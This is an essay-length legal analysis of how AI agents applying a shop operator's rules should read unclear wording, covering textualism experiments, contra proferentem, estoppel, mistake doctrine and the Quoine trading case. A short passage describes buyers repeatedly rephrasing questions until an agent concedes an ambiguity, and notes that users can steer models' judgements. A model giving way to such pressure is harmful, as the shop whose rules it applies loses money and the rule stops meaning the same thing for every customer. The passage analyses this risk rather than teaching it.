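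Judges may also let consequences influence a decision without admitting it, so someone who plans by a statute's words has to guess which results a judge will dislike. Dove, in *Absurdity in Disguise*, argues that judges who dislike the result of applying a statute's ordinary meaning use that result to find the text ambiguous, which lets them bring in other methods of interpretation. Dove blames the spread of textualism, because judges who can no longer object openly to a result must present their objections as arguments about wording. Krishnakumar (2026), in *Practical Consequences in Statutory Interpretation*, similarly contrasts textualists' long-standing criticism of reasoning from consequences with what textualist judges do in practice.

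In *Faces of Formalism*, Pojanowski (2026) suggests why textualism can seem as open-ended as the methods it was supposed to replace. He separates two things people want from it, loyalty to the original source of the law and constraint through predictable rules of interpretation. A reader can have the first without the second. After decades of contrary rulings, the *Bostock* majority returned to what the words of the 1964 statute required. This was loyal to the source, but many employers had not predicted it. People who rely on rules need predictability most, and a faithful return to the text may not give it to them.

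### The driver who used mouthwash

The best evidence that words help people predict one another comes from experiments on ordinary readers. In one described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida asked people about a rule against vehicles in the park. Driving a car through at full speed violates both the words and the purpose of the rule. Mounting a working truck on a pedestal violates only the words, and walking around swinging a chainsaw violates only the purpose. Both text and purpose affected people's judgments, but text counted for more. People most often judged that the driver had broken the rule, then the person with the truck, then the person with the chainsaw.

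Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, extended this work to 15 countries. Their studies had 5,794 participants in total. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the rules, which was meant to prevent accidents and punished any driver whose breath test showed a trace of alcohol. A driver who has just used mouthwash containing alcohol breaks the rule's wording but endangers nobody. A driver who has taken ecstasy is dangerous but passes the test.

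Participants generally followed the letter of a rule more than its spirit. This tendency was much stronger in some countries than in others, because people's moral opinions of the drivers affected their answers to different degrees. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set their moral opinions aside, and they followed the text more closely.

Hannikainen and colleagues then looked into why textualism might arise. They had pairs of people play a game in which they had an incentive to give the same answer about a rule but could not communicate. With that incentive, players kept closer to the rule's literal meaning.

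A little arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose a share *p* of people privately think that the mouthwash driver broke the rule, and the rest think he didn't. If two strangers each answer honestly, the probability that they agree is:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If *p* is 0.6, the chance of a match is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, barely better than tossing coins. A player who wants to match her partner should therefore ignore her own opinion and choose the answer her partner is more likely to give. A modest lean towards the text can then become a near-universal convention, because two players who each expect the literal answer from the other will both choose it, even if neither privately believes it.

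Two people who have lost each other in a city may both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a meeting point a focal point. Hannikainen and colleagues argue that a rule's literal meaning works the same way for people who disagree morally about its purpose. *Legal Interpretation as Coordination* (2025), a chapter co-written by team member Kevin Tobia, applies the idea to judges. They want their interpretations to match those of other judges, officials and the public, and plain meaning often gives them a point to converge on.

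The case for treating the words as a focal point is even stronger with the chairs. The participants knew that the alcohol rule was meant to prevent accidents, and the incentive to coordinate still led them to follow the words. The chair buyers didn't know the manager's purpose, so they could not have coordinated on it.

### When experience replaces the words

Past success with the same partner can also serve as a focal point, just as a text can. In the University of Tartu collection, Salima Issina-Shorman, Hannikainen and Christophe Heintz report two follow-up experiments in which people played with the same partner more than once. In the first, with 176 participants, those who had already coordinated successfully with a textualist partner were more likely to condemn the mouthwash driver and clear the ecstasy driver. Those whose partner had read the rule by its purpose were less likely to.

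Some players drew a different lesson from the same history. When a partner had condemned the mouthwash driver, they concluded that the partner was strict rather than loyal to the text. A customer can misread a shop's practice in the same way if she mistakes one refund made out of kindness for a policy.

The second experiment, with 175 participants, introduced a new rule. Participants who had played with a textualist partner carried that approach over to the new rule, but those who had played with a purposivist partner did not. This is one small experiment, but it fits a simple explanation. Someone who knows that her partner follows a rule's words can apply that knowledge to any rule she can read, while someone whose partner follows a rule's purpose must still work out the purpose of the new one. For example, a customer who has seen a shop's agent read the returns rule generously, in line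 with its evident purpose, may have little idea how the agent will read the delivery rule.

None of these experiments can show that the literal reading is the right one. Players were rewarded for matching each other's answers, and they would have earned the same reward if everyone had converged on the rule's purpose. The mouthwash driver might reasonably complain that it doesn't help him if strangers can agree on his punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that deciding whether lawyers should give priority to the text requires normative argument.

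The game also leaves out conflict, because both players want to agree. When a shop and a buyer disagree about £150, the buyer wants to predict the agent, but the agent has no reward for being predictable. The experiment gives the shop a reason to adopt the literal reading only if the shop wants customers to be able to plan around its rules. Most shops that publish a returns policy do want that, because few customers will buy chairs under a policy they can't count on.

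### When the rule belongs to an operator

The textualist argument was made for statutes, which anyone can look up. An operator's rule may be on a public page or in a prompt that no customer sees, and an agent may have applied it thousands of times or never. Which reading protects the people who have already acted depends on these facts.

| What outsiders can see | What they probably planned by | Which reading protects them |
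| --- | --- | --- |
| A published rule, with no practice in similar cases | The words, or a purpose that is obvious from the page | The literal reading, unless the purpose is obvious |
| A published rule and a practice that departs from it | The practice if they know of it, the words if they don't | Neither reading protects everyone |
| A private rule and a steady practice | The practice | The reading the agent has been applying |
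| A private rule and no practice | Nothing to do with the rule | Neither, since nobody has relied on it |

The chairs case belongs in the first row if the buyer has only read the page. The textualist argument is strongest here, and an agent would harm her if it looked for intent, as it was trained to do, or read the rule broadly, as researchers found several models tend to do. The lamp customer who returns her online order on day 20 is in the second row. A newcomer who read "in our shop" and bought elsewhere because of it has relied on the words, but she loses nothing if the agent keeps refunding others, so continuing the practice does the least damage.

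Models can also identify the ordinary meaning reasonably well. When Martínez gave leading AI models the same 180 disputes, they predicted how most readers would understand the words about as well as the judges' rulings did, but no better. The models that had to recover hidden contract terms did much worse when the parties had agreed to something unusual. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but they give some reason to trust an agent more about what customers would take a sentence to mean than about what an unconventional manager wanted.

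An operator's rule also differs from a statute because the agent can usually ask the person who wrote it. The *Bostock* majority could not question the Congress of 1964, but the shop's agent can message the manager and may have an answer within the hour, so it doesn't need to guess the rule's purpose. That removes one textualist worry, that interpreters will pass off their own preferences as the drafter's. But an answer in June comes too late to help buyers who had to decide in May. The manager also now knows that forty chairs are being returned, and may remember the rule's purpose in a way that suits the shop.

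Because the manager is available, reading the rule literally also does less harm. When a court applies the words of a badly drafted statute, people may have to live with the result for years until the legislature amends it. The manager can add "except made-to-measure goods" to the page before the next customer orders, so following the words costs the shop only the refunds on chairs it has already sold.

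## Should an unclear rule be read against the operator who wrote it?

A rule's wording settles a dispute only if it has one ordinary meaning. If it has two, a court may choose the one that is worse for whoever wrote the rule. Lawyers call this contra proferentem, Latin for "against the one putting it forward."

The chair buyers don't need this doctrine, because "any item" has only one ordinary meaning and the manager's unstated purpose doesn't make the wording ambiguous. The shop would also gain little by calling its own sentence unclear, because a court that agreed would probably read the sentence against the shop if nothing else settled its meaning.

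Suppose the manager had written "standard items may be returned within 30 days for a full refund". The chair is a regular design in the catalogue, but the shop cuts each one to the buyer's measurements. It is unclear whether the chair is a standard item.

### From two readings to one

A court would work through the sentence roughly as follows:

1. Find two reasonable readings. "Standard items" could mean everything in the regular catalogue, as opposed to one-off commissions, or only goods in standard sizes. It could conceivably mean goods that meet a safety standard, but no ordinary shopper would read it that way, so that reading doesn't count.
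2. Try the ordinary tools of interpretation, such as the rest of the page and the circumstances of the sale.
3. If both readings survive, identify the drafter, here the shop.
4. Choose the reading less favourable to the drafter, so the buyer gets her refund.

The second step decides many cases. Open Casebook's *Contract Law* reproduces section 202 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of American contract law. Under that section, courts should read related writings together, give words their generally prevailing meaning, and give great weight to the parties' principal purpose if they can find it. The shop would win at this step if its order form described the chair as "bespoke, not part of our standard range", and the buyer would win if the form said "our standard chair, in your size".

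Section 206 covers the remaining cases. When a court chooses among reasonable meanings, it generally prefers the one that is worse for the party "who supplies the words" or who otherwise produced the document. Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial law, lists the section under considerations of fairness and the public interest. That heading suggests that the American Law Institute didn't see the rule mainly as a way to find out what anyone meant.

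### Last resort or first response

The US Supreme Court took that view in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). A hacker had tricked an employee of Lamps Plus, a lighting retailer, into disclosing the tax information of about 1,300 workers. Frank Varela, one of them, sued on behalf of the group, but he had signed an agreement to arbitrate disputes with the company. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the agreement ambiguous about whether workers could arbitrate as a group. It applied California's version of contra proferentem and read the agreement against Lamps Plus.

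The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts described contra proferentem as a last resort, for use only after a court has failed to discover what the parties intended. Federal arbitration law requires consent to group arbitration, and the majority held that the doctrine can't supply that consent because it applies only when the court can't determine the parties' intent. The decision leaves the states free to use the doctrine in ordinary contract disputes.

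Not all the justices thought the text was ambiguous. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Thomas thought it clearly required individual arbitration, while Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought it clearly allowed group arbitration.

Courts are more willing to apply the doctrine against insurers. Law360 (2022) traces it in New York insurance law to at least the 1880s and quotes Chief Judge Cardozo, who wrote in 1929 that "in the presence of ambiguity we adhere to the construction adverse to the insurer". Insurers write nearly all the wording in their policies, often with large teams of lawyers.

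Consumer contracts get similar treatment. Justia's *CACI No. 320. Interpretation*, a model instruction for California juries, applies the doctrine only when other rules leave uncertainty. But it quotes a decision that applies the doctrine "with particular force" to contracts of adhesion, the take-it-or-leave-it forms that a customer can't negotiate. The furniture shop's returns page is one of these. The shop is British, and section 69 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 is simpler than any of the American rules. If a term in a consumer contract or notice could have different meanings, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails. The interior designer can't use that section because she buys for her business.

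Under a newer American approach, courts should interpret standard terms to fulfil consumers' reasonable expectations. Arbel and Hoffman, who cite the 2024 Restatement on consumer contracts for this approach, doubt that it will help consumers much, because people learn what to expect from the contracts firms already give them. A shopper who has dealt with many shops that refuse returns on made-to-measure goods may expect this one to refuse too. Under contra proferentem, she would get the refund anyway, provided that the reading in her favour was also reasonable.

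### Why should the drafter lose?

One justification is that the shop can clarify the rule in less time than its customers can. If the manager needs ten minutes to rewrite the sentence, and each of the forty buyers needs ten minutes to ask what it means, the rewrite saves the customers almost seven hours. AI agents make asking faster, since a shopping agent can send the question in seconds, but they also make it easier to find the problem before anyone buys. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes AI "formalizer agents" that search for outcomes a draft allows but its parties wouldn't want. If a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require the dates to match, the agent would show the parties a trip that satisfies every clause but that nobody could take. A similar tool could have shown the manager a chair cut to size and asked whether it was standard. The shop's correction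 would also reach people who never ask, such as the designer.

A second justification concerns incentives. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the penalty default, a rule that fills a gap in a contract with a term one party would dislike, which gives that party a reason to speak up. Their best-known illustration is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late. The court refused to award the profits lost while the mill stood idle, because the mill had not made clear to the carrier what a delay would cost. This gives customers who face unusual losses a reason to mention them before shipping. Contra proferentem similarly gives a shop that wants to exclude some goods a reason to say so clearly.

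The pressure works less well on a drafter who has overlooked the question. The manager can't disclose an exclusion he or she never thought of, though the prospect of paying for forty chairs is a reason to reread old rules when the product range changes. The incentive is also only to write clear rules, not fair ones. The doctrine gives a buyer no help against "No returns on anything cut to size", because that rule is clear. Few buyers will see the clearer wording anyway. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study of 48,154 people shopping for software online, in which only one or two in a thousand opened the licence.

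Some evidence also suggests that drafters don't respond as the theory predicts. Boardman (2006) argues in *Contra Proferentem* that ambiguous boilerplate keeps spreading even though courts increasingly punish it. Boardman's explanation is that once judges have settled what an unclear clause means, a firm may prefer it to clear wording that no court has tested. The popular explanation is that firms use vague promises to lure customers, but this would work only on customers who read the language, understood it and took comfort in it. Like a firm with a settled clause, an operator could become attached to a vague rule because it knows from its logs, which its customers don't have, how its agent applies the rule.

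The third justification, unequal bargaining power, fits insurance and shop policies well, and the *Lamps Plus* majority treated it as the doctrine's main basis. Kagan defended the doctrine on nearly opposite grounds, calling it "as even-handed as contract rules come". She reasoned that the same rule would have counted against Varela if he had drafted the agreement. But a rule that depends only on who drafted the words will sometimes hurt the weaker side. If a one-person workshop writes its own returns page and a hotel chain orders 200 chairs, a court that applied the doctrine mechanically would read the page against the workshop. vLex's *V.31. G. Construction Against The Draftsman*, part of a guide to New York law, advises that the principle shouldn't control a negotiated contract, which avoids some of these results.

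### An agent that works for the drafter

Contra proferentem is a doctrine judges use to resolve disputes by reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it. It doesn't require a shop's own staff to do the same, and an agent with a duty to the shop can't treat every doubt as permission to favour the customer. The agent can still use the doctrine to predict what the shop owes. If a court would probably order the £150 refund, refusing it may just add legal costs.

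That prediction's accuracy depends on how thoroughly the agent first looks for evidence of what the rule means. A court applies section 206 after both sides have produced their evidence, whereas the returns agent may have seen only one sentence in a prompt. If it read the rule against the shop without looking further, it would grant refunds that a court would have refused after seeing the order form. An AI that works for neither side has no conflict of loyalty. A marketplace's dispute agent could read a seller's terms against the seller as a judge would, but it would face the same conflict as the returns agent if the dispute were about the marketplace's own terms.

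*ContextCov* (2026) describes a software tool that applies something like a penalty default. It turns developers' written instructions for coding agents into automatic checks, and interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. If a developer writes "Use pnpm" (a program for installing other people's code), the tool blocks three rival programs everywhere, even though a human might read the instruction more narrowly. Developers who find this too strict can rewrite the instruction or mark an exception.

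Reading a vague instruction strictly works when the person who wrote it is harmed by that reading and can fix the wording. A returns agent that did the same would refuse whenever it was unsure, since refusal is the cautious choice for the shop. Buyers would then be harmed by the vague wording, and they can't edit the prompt. The shop would have less reason to clarify its policy, which is the opposite of what Ayres and Gertner wanted.

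### Templates and machine-written rules

The shop's manager may have copied the returns rule from a template or asked a chatbot to draft it, rather than writing it. Janzen, a lawyer, suggests in *When AI Becomes a Drafter of Contracts* that an AI-drafted contract essentially has no drafter unless courts decide that the person who typed the prompts is one.

Existing law mostly avoids this problem because the rule applies to the party that supplied the sentence, whoever composed it. vLex's *Section 2.20 Ambiguities Should Be Construed Against the Drafter* (2016), a guide to Missouri law, says a party counts as the drafter if it "adopted and submitted the language", which can include a party using a form. Section 206 refers to the party who supplies the words, and the title of Trans-Lex's *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term* describes the international principle the same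 way. The shop put the sentence on its website, so it counts against the shop whether the manager, a template company or a model wrote it.

Asking who supplied the words can also help an operator. Large insurance customers sometimes have their own broker write a policy and offer it to several insurers, who can't get the wording changed. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *Returning Contra Proferentem to Its Roots* (2012), reading that policy against the insurers would reverse the doctrine. Shops may soon be in a similar position if customers' AI agents bring their own terms. A shop that accepts an agent's standard purchase terms shouldn't lose a dispute about their meaning just because it is the shop.

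The doctrine is harder to apply to a clause that two agents wrote together. If a buyer's agent proposes "standard items", the shop's agent adds "excluding special orders" and the buyer's agent changes "special" to "custom", their logs may record every edit without showing who caused the ambiguity. The California Supreme Court considered a similar problem with human drafters in 2008, in a dispute between a medical centre and the biotechnology company Genentech. It accepted that a jury might be unable to tell who had caused an uncertainty, but held that judges may still instruct juries on the doctrine.

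### Buyers who go looking for ambiguity

If every ambiguity is read against the shop, customers have a reason to look for ambiguities. An employee at a returns desk can stop listening after the third argument, but an AI agent may let a buyer rephrase the question all evening, or start a new conversation in which the agent doesn't remember the last one.

Suppose the agent correctly regards "any stock item" as clear 90% of the time, but one phrasing in ten leads it to admit a second reading. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is:

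1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

So a persistent buyer would usually get her refund, even though the rule is clear to everyone else. The 10% is invented, but Arbel and Hoffman cite research by Waldon and colleagues, who found that users can easily steer models' judgements about language towards what the users already believe. Arbel and Hoffman also cite a study of people, whose policy preferences strongly biased their answers about whether a statute was ambiguous.

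The requirement that both readings be reasonable is the main protection, but someone independent has to apply it. A shop could submit its sentence to a panel of models in advance, like the five judges in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, with a fixed prompt and no customer present. One model may be wrong, so a four-to-one vote wouldn't prove that the dissenting reading was reasonable. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so even unanimity wouldn't prove the sentence clear. Arbel and Hoffman therefore say that a panel makes a result easier to replicate and contest, but doesn't verify it independently.

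### When two groups have relied

Reading a rule against its drafter helps the person in dispute with the drafter, but someone else may have planned on the other reading. Suppose the furniture site sells chairs for independent workshops and deducts any refund from the workshop's payment. A buyer thinks "standard items" covers her cut-to-size chair, but the workshop set its price on the understanding that it doesn't.

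A court could protect both the buyer and the workshop by reading the rule against the site in each case, so that the buyer may return the chair and the site may not deduct the refund from the workshop. The site then pays the £150 itself, which is fair if its wording misled both of them. An AI agent is likely to act differently. Once it has concluded that the chair is a standard item, it may refund the buyer and debit the workshop in the same minute. A doctrine meant to make the drafter pay would then cost a small supplier £150. To avoid this, the agent would have to ask separately, for each person affected, who supplied the words and who will bear the loss.

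Money can't always solve the problem. Suppose a theatre's booking rule says that members' reserved seats go back on sale "one day before the show", and the show starts at 7 p.m. on Saturday. A member thinks she has until 7 p.m. on Friday to pay. Another customer thinks the seats are available from Friday morning, and the theatre's agent sells him the member's seat at noon that day. Both readings are reasonable and the theatre wrote the rule, but only one customer can have the seat. Reading the rule against the theatre doesn't settle which one, because it supports whichever customer is complaining.

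Section 155 of the same Restatement lets courts correct a document that fails to record what the parties agreed, except to the extent that the correction would unfairly affect third parties such as good-faith purchasers. Section 206 has no such express limit, though the word "generally" gives a judge some discretion.

### Does the drafter need a mind?

Arbel and Hoffman end their article with a doubt about contracts that AI agents write. They argue that every tool of interpretation, including contra proferentem, "presupposes a human principal" whose mental states a court is trying to discover. They suggest that intent might "migrate upstream", so that courts would look for it in the instructions people gave their agents, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

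Their point is much stronger for intent and assent than for contra proferentem. According to the *Lamps Plus* majority, a court turns to the doctrine when it can't determine what the parties meant. The court then needs to know who supplied the words, and a company can supply words that no human there has read. The arguments from cost and incentives also still apply, since the company pays the refund and can change the rule.

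Gervais and Nay (2026) offer the start of a broader reply in *The Phantom Agent*, which predates Arbel and Hoffman's article. They argue that courts infer, impute and sometimes invent legal intent to allocate blame and manage risk, so it was never simply a report of someone's state of mind. Courts can therefore do the same for conduct that an AI produces, and Gervais and Nay would keep humans responsible for it. American legislatures have already done something similar for contract formation. Hoffman notes in *Agentic...Zombies?* that 49 states have adopted a uniform act under which electronic agents can form a contract that no individual has reviewed. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine".

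In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman replies that Gervais and Nay are only sometimes right. Whether a company is bound is a separate question from what it is bound to do. When the wording is ambiguous, courts often ask what the parties understood, and an AI agent can't reliably tell them. If asked why it accepted a clause, it composes a new explanation each time, and these may differ. Hoffman drafts a sample clause that would keep prompts and reasoning logs out of most disputes about meaning. Such a clause would probably make contra proferentem more important, because a court with less evidence of intent would turn sooner to that rule, which is a last resort.

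Reading an unclear rule against whoever wrote it would usually favour the buyer when the rule is a shop's published policy. It may not help her if her own agent negotiated the wording and nobody can say which side supplied it. Hoffman notes that when tie-breakers like this one fail, courts can also treat the contract as void because the parties never agreed. A buyer who had planned on a refund clause could then have to argue over whether there was a sale at all.

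## When does reliance on the words bind the operator, and when does it not?

A customer who can't prove a contract may still be able to hold the shop to its words because she acted on them. Lawyers call this estoppel, a bar on going back on a promise or statement that someone has reasonably relied on. A buyer who knew the shop had made a mistake usually has a weaker claim than one who believed the page, and judges disagree about how to tell the two apart when software made the deal.

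### A promise that someone acted on

Courts traditionally enforced a promise only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. In *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, an Alabama case from the 1840s, a man wrote to his brother's widow that if she came to see him, he would let her have a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved about sixty miles with her children. He housed her comfortably for two years, moved her to a shabby house in the woods, and then told her to leave. A jury awarded her $200, but the appeal court reversed the verdict because he had only promised a gift. Judge Ormond, who wrote the opinion, thought the trouble of moving should count as consideration, but his colleagues outvoted him.

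Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* prints the case beside section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which would give the widow a better claim today. Samuel Williston, who thought the uncle owed his nephew the full $1,000, named this kind of claim promissory estoppel in 1920. It has four elements:

1. The shop makes a promise.
2. The shop should reasonably expect the promise to lead somebody to act, or to hold back from acting.
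3. Somebody does so because of the promise.
4. Only enforcing the promise can avoid injustice.

Most of the chair buyers don't need section 90. They paid while the page promised refunds, so their money was consideration and they can sue on the contract. Section 90 matters more for promises that nobody paid for. Suppose the shop's prompt lets the agent extend the 30-day refund period "where reasonable". On day 25 a buyer explains that her new floor won't be ready for another two weeks, and the agent gives her until day 44. On day 40 the agent concludes that the manager meant to allow extensions only for late deliveries, and it refuses her refund.

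The agent's promise was definite, and the shop should expect a customer with two extra weeks to use them. The third element depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she would have returned the chair by day 30, the promise cost her a refund. If she had already decided to keep the chair, she didn't rely on the promise.

Waiting counts as reliance. In one of the Restatement's examples, a man who has injured someone asks the victim to drop a lawsuit and start again in another court, although the one-year limit for suing has passed. If the victim agrees, the man can't use the limit as a defence.

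On the fourth element, courts consider how reasonable the reliance was, how substantial it was compared with the remedy the person wants, and how formal the promise was. A chat message is informal, but the shop chose to answer questions about returns by chat. By waiting, the buyer gave up the £150 refund she now wants.

A vague promise is harder to enforce, though the promisor's conduct can make it clearer. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), a couple in Maine had often talked of leaving land to their children. Their daughter built a house on it for about $200,000, and her father did much of the foundation work and carpentry. The parents then refused to give her a deed. The trial judge found their statements too indefinite to enforce, but Maine's highest court sent the case back, noting that the judge had not considered the parents' actions along with their statements. By similar reasoning, a line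 such as "we want you to love your chair" might amount to a promise of refunds once the shop has given refunds to twenty customers who didn't love theirs.

Section 90 also covers reliance by "a third person". The original 1932 version, which the California Supreme Court quoted in a dispute over a subcontractor's bid, covered only the person who received the promise. The change gives the interior designer an argument even though she bought nothing from the shop. She would have to show that the shop should have expected people like her to rely on its returns page, which would be easier if the shop advertised to designers.

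### Statements of fact

The older form, equitable estoppel, rests on a statement of fact. If one person states something as fact and another reasonably acts on it, the first can't later deny it at the other's expense. Suppose the agent tells a buyer that the warehouse has received her chair, and she throws away the carrier's receipt. If the shop later finds no record of the chair, it should not be able to defeat her claim by demanding the receipt. (Courts are much slower to apply estoppel against governments.)

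"Our policy covers this chair" is harder to classify. It describes the shop's policy, which is a matter of fact, but most customers would also take it as a promise to pay. The shop might argue that it was only the agent's opinion about an unclear rule. That argument would be weak because the shop wrote the rule, especially if the agent expressed no doubt. If the agent had said "I think so, but the manager hasn't confirmed it," the buyer would have had much less to rely on.

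### A rent cut in wartime

In *Central London Property Trust Limited v. High Trees House Limited* (1946), the English judge Alfred Denning had to decide how long such a promise lasts. In 1937 a company had leased a new block of flats to its subsidiary for 99 years, at a ground rent of £2,500 a year. People left London during the war, and the subsidiary couldn't fill the flats. In January 1940 the landlord confirmed in writing that it would halve the rent to £1,250.

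By early 1945 the flats were full, but the subsidiary went on paying half. That September the receiver running the landlord's affairs checked the lease, demanded the full rent and claimed arrears of £7,916. To test the law, he sued for only £625, the shortfall for the last two quarters of 1945.

The subsidiary had given nothing in return for the reduction. Denning held that the promise was binding anyway, because the landlord meant the subsidiary to act on it and the subsidiary did. But he held that the promise applied only while the flats were partly empty, so the landlord won its £625. On his reasoning, the landlord could not have recovered the rent it gave up during the war, but it had not sued for that rent, so this better-known part of the judgment didn't affect the result.

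The landlord's letter gave no end date for the rent cut, and the subsidiary argued that the cut applied for all 99 years of the lease. Denning limited the letter to its purpose because everyone involved had understood the cut to be temporary. The furniture shop can't use that reasoning, because its buyers didn't know the manager was thinking only of stock goods.

The case does let the shop change its policy for the future. It can stop granting extensions tomorrow, or exclude made-to-measure chairs from the next order onwards. Denning said an estoppel might end when the conditions behind it pass or when the other side receives notice. Notice would be the fairer rule for a customer, because she can't see when an agent changes its interpretation, whereas the subsidiary could see its own flats filling up. If the agent had corrected itself on day 27, she could still have returned the chair within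 the original 30 days and lost very little, but by day 40 that period had ended.

Denning noted that English courts had not gone so far as to award damages for breaking this kind of promise. They had only stopped the person who made it from acting inconsistently with it. If the shop is British, the buyer with the unfinished floor can work within that limit because her contract includes a right to return the chair. She needs estoppel only to stop the shop from pleading the 30-day deadline. The designer has no contract with the shop to enforce, so the English doctrine would probably not help her, although section 90 might.

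### The £35 and the £150

Under section 90, a court may limit the remedy "as justice requires". In a Restatement example, a distributor mistakenly tells an applicant that a radio manufacturer has accepted him as a dealer and will soon send at least 30 radios. The applicant spends $1,150 getting ready, but never receives the dealership or the radios. He recovers the $1,150 but not the profit he would have made on the radios.

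The same approach could limit the chair buyer to recovering her £35 reliance loss. If a court decided that the returns page was not part of her contract, perhaps because the order form said that it contained all the terms, she might have only an estoppel claim. An American court could then award her the £35 and return the chair, instead of awarding the £150 the page promised.

The smaller award makes most sense when the promise was an honest mistake. In a variation on the radio example, the distributor lies with the manufacturer's approval and also makes the applicant buy a dead dealer's business. The applicant can then recover both his expenses and his lost profit from the manufacturer. A shop that left "any item" on its page to attract customers, while planning to refuse the chairs, would similarly have a weak case for the smaller award.

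Under the Restatement's commentary, damages also should not normally leave someone better off than if the promisor had kept the promise. So a buyer who lost £165 because she would not otherwise have bought a chair would probably still have to pay the £15 postage herself.

### Mistakes the other side could see

Estoppel protects only reasonable reliance, and contract law has a similar limit, called unilateral mistake, for obvious mistakes by one side. If a seller quotes a price per pound when the trade always sells by the piece, a buyer who recognises the mistake can't hold the seller to it.

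Under the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a judgment about automated trading, there was never a contract if the buyer actually knew that the seller was mistaken about a term. Deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing it. If she didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if she also behaved unconscionably. Even then, it can decline to do so if an innocent third party has since bought the goods.

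The first version applies only to mistakes about the terms of the deal. In *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats he believed were old, though the farmer was selling new ones. The judges said the farmer could keep quiet about the trainer's error unless he knew the trainer thought the terms of the deal required old oats. In 2008, an English court applied the rule to a shipping dispute. One company had settled a claim while mistaken about the date a ship finished unloading. The other company noticed the mistake and said nothing, and the court upheld the settlement.

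This is a problem for the furniture shop. If the manager had meant to type 20 days and typed 30, the mistake would concern a term. But the manager typed "any item" on purpose, wrongly assuming that the shop would only ever sell goods it could resell. That looks more like a mistake about circumstances. On this view, even a buyer who guessed the mistake might be able to insist on her refund.

American courts can be more forgiving of the person who made the mistake. In the California Supreme Court's *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), a newspaper's errors caused a car dealer's advertisement to list a used Jaguar at $25,995. The dealer had spent $35,000 on the car and later sold it for $38,399. Brian Donovan had seen similar Jaguars elsewhere for $8,000 to $10,000 more, but a salesperson told him that a Lexus dealer might well sell a Jaguar for less. He offered the advertised price. The sales manager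 apologised, refused to sell, and offered to pay for his fuel, time and effort, in effect his reliance losses. Donovan declined and sued.

The court held that the buyer had a contract and accepted that he hadn't known of the error, but it still let the dealer cancel. The dealer had made the mistake in good faith and did not bear the risk of it, and the court thought enforcing the price would be unconscionable. Two justices dissented.

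The chair buyers have a better case than Donovan, although the furniture shop could argue that it, too, faces a heavy loss, since it would refund the full price and get back a chair that few people want. The buyers have paid, and some of them chose this shop because of its returns policy. Donovan found out about the mistake before he had paid anything, and he had wasted little more than a drive when the sale was cancelled. A customer who sold her old car after a bot offered her a replacement for $14,000 instead of $16,000 would also have a better case than Donovan, because she had acted on the offer and the error was smaller.

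Whether the operator should bear the risk of a mistake is a separate question. Under section 154 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party bears that risk if the contract assigns it to them, if a court finds it reasonable to do so, or if they knew that their knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway. The last ground could apply to many operators. A shop that lets a model apply its rules without testing unusual products knows that it can't predict every answer. Under section 157, carelessness alone doesn't prevent relief, but that section covers failing to discover the facts, not deciding to proceed without them.

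### Correcting the document

Under a remedy called reformation, a court can sometimes rewrite a document that doesn't match what the parties agreed. Suppose a hotel agrees by telephone that it can't return twelve chairs made to its measurements. The shop's AI drafts the contract with the usual returns sentence, and neither side spots the error before signing. Section 155 of the Restatement allows a court to add the missing exception, because both sides had agreed to it. The shop could not use section 155 against the forty buyers, who never agreed to an exception for their chairs.

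The remedy can also apply when only one side was mistaken. *Reformation*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide, includes cases in which the other side committed fraud or misrepresented something. *Supreme Court Sets Reformation Rules*, from the law firm Morris James, reports a Delaware ruling that a court may correct one party's mistake if the other knew of it and kept quiet. Failing to read the contract doesn't by itself prevent the mistaken party from getting the correction. If the hotel's purchasing manager saw that the exception was missing and signed without mentioning it, the shop could probably still get it restored.

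The rights of third parties limit this power. Suppose the hotel sells the chairs to a café a week later, together with the right to return them, and the café reads the contract and pays extra for that right. Because section 155 protects good-faith purchasers, the shop could hold the hotel to what they agreed by telephone but would have to take the chairs back from the café.

The designer's position is weaker than the café's because she only made plans based on a web page, while the café bought a right under the document. Section 155 refers to the "rights" of third parties, and a plan is not usually a right.

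### Ether at 250 times the market rate

*Quoine* is the closest of these cases to the returns agent, because an operator tried to escape the wording of its own rule after its software produced a result the operator didn't want. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and its program placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which then lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade between ether and bitcoin. Somebody had also switched off the alert that should have reported the failure.

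Over the next six days, the supply of orders shrank. On 19 April, the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of it, had added a fallback price so that the software could keep running if there were too few orders. The fallback was 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. One of the two customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

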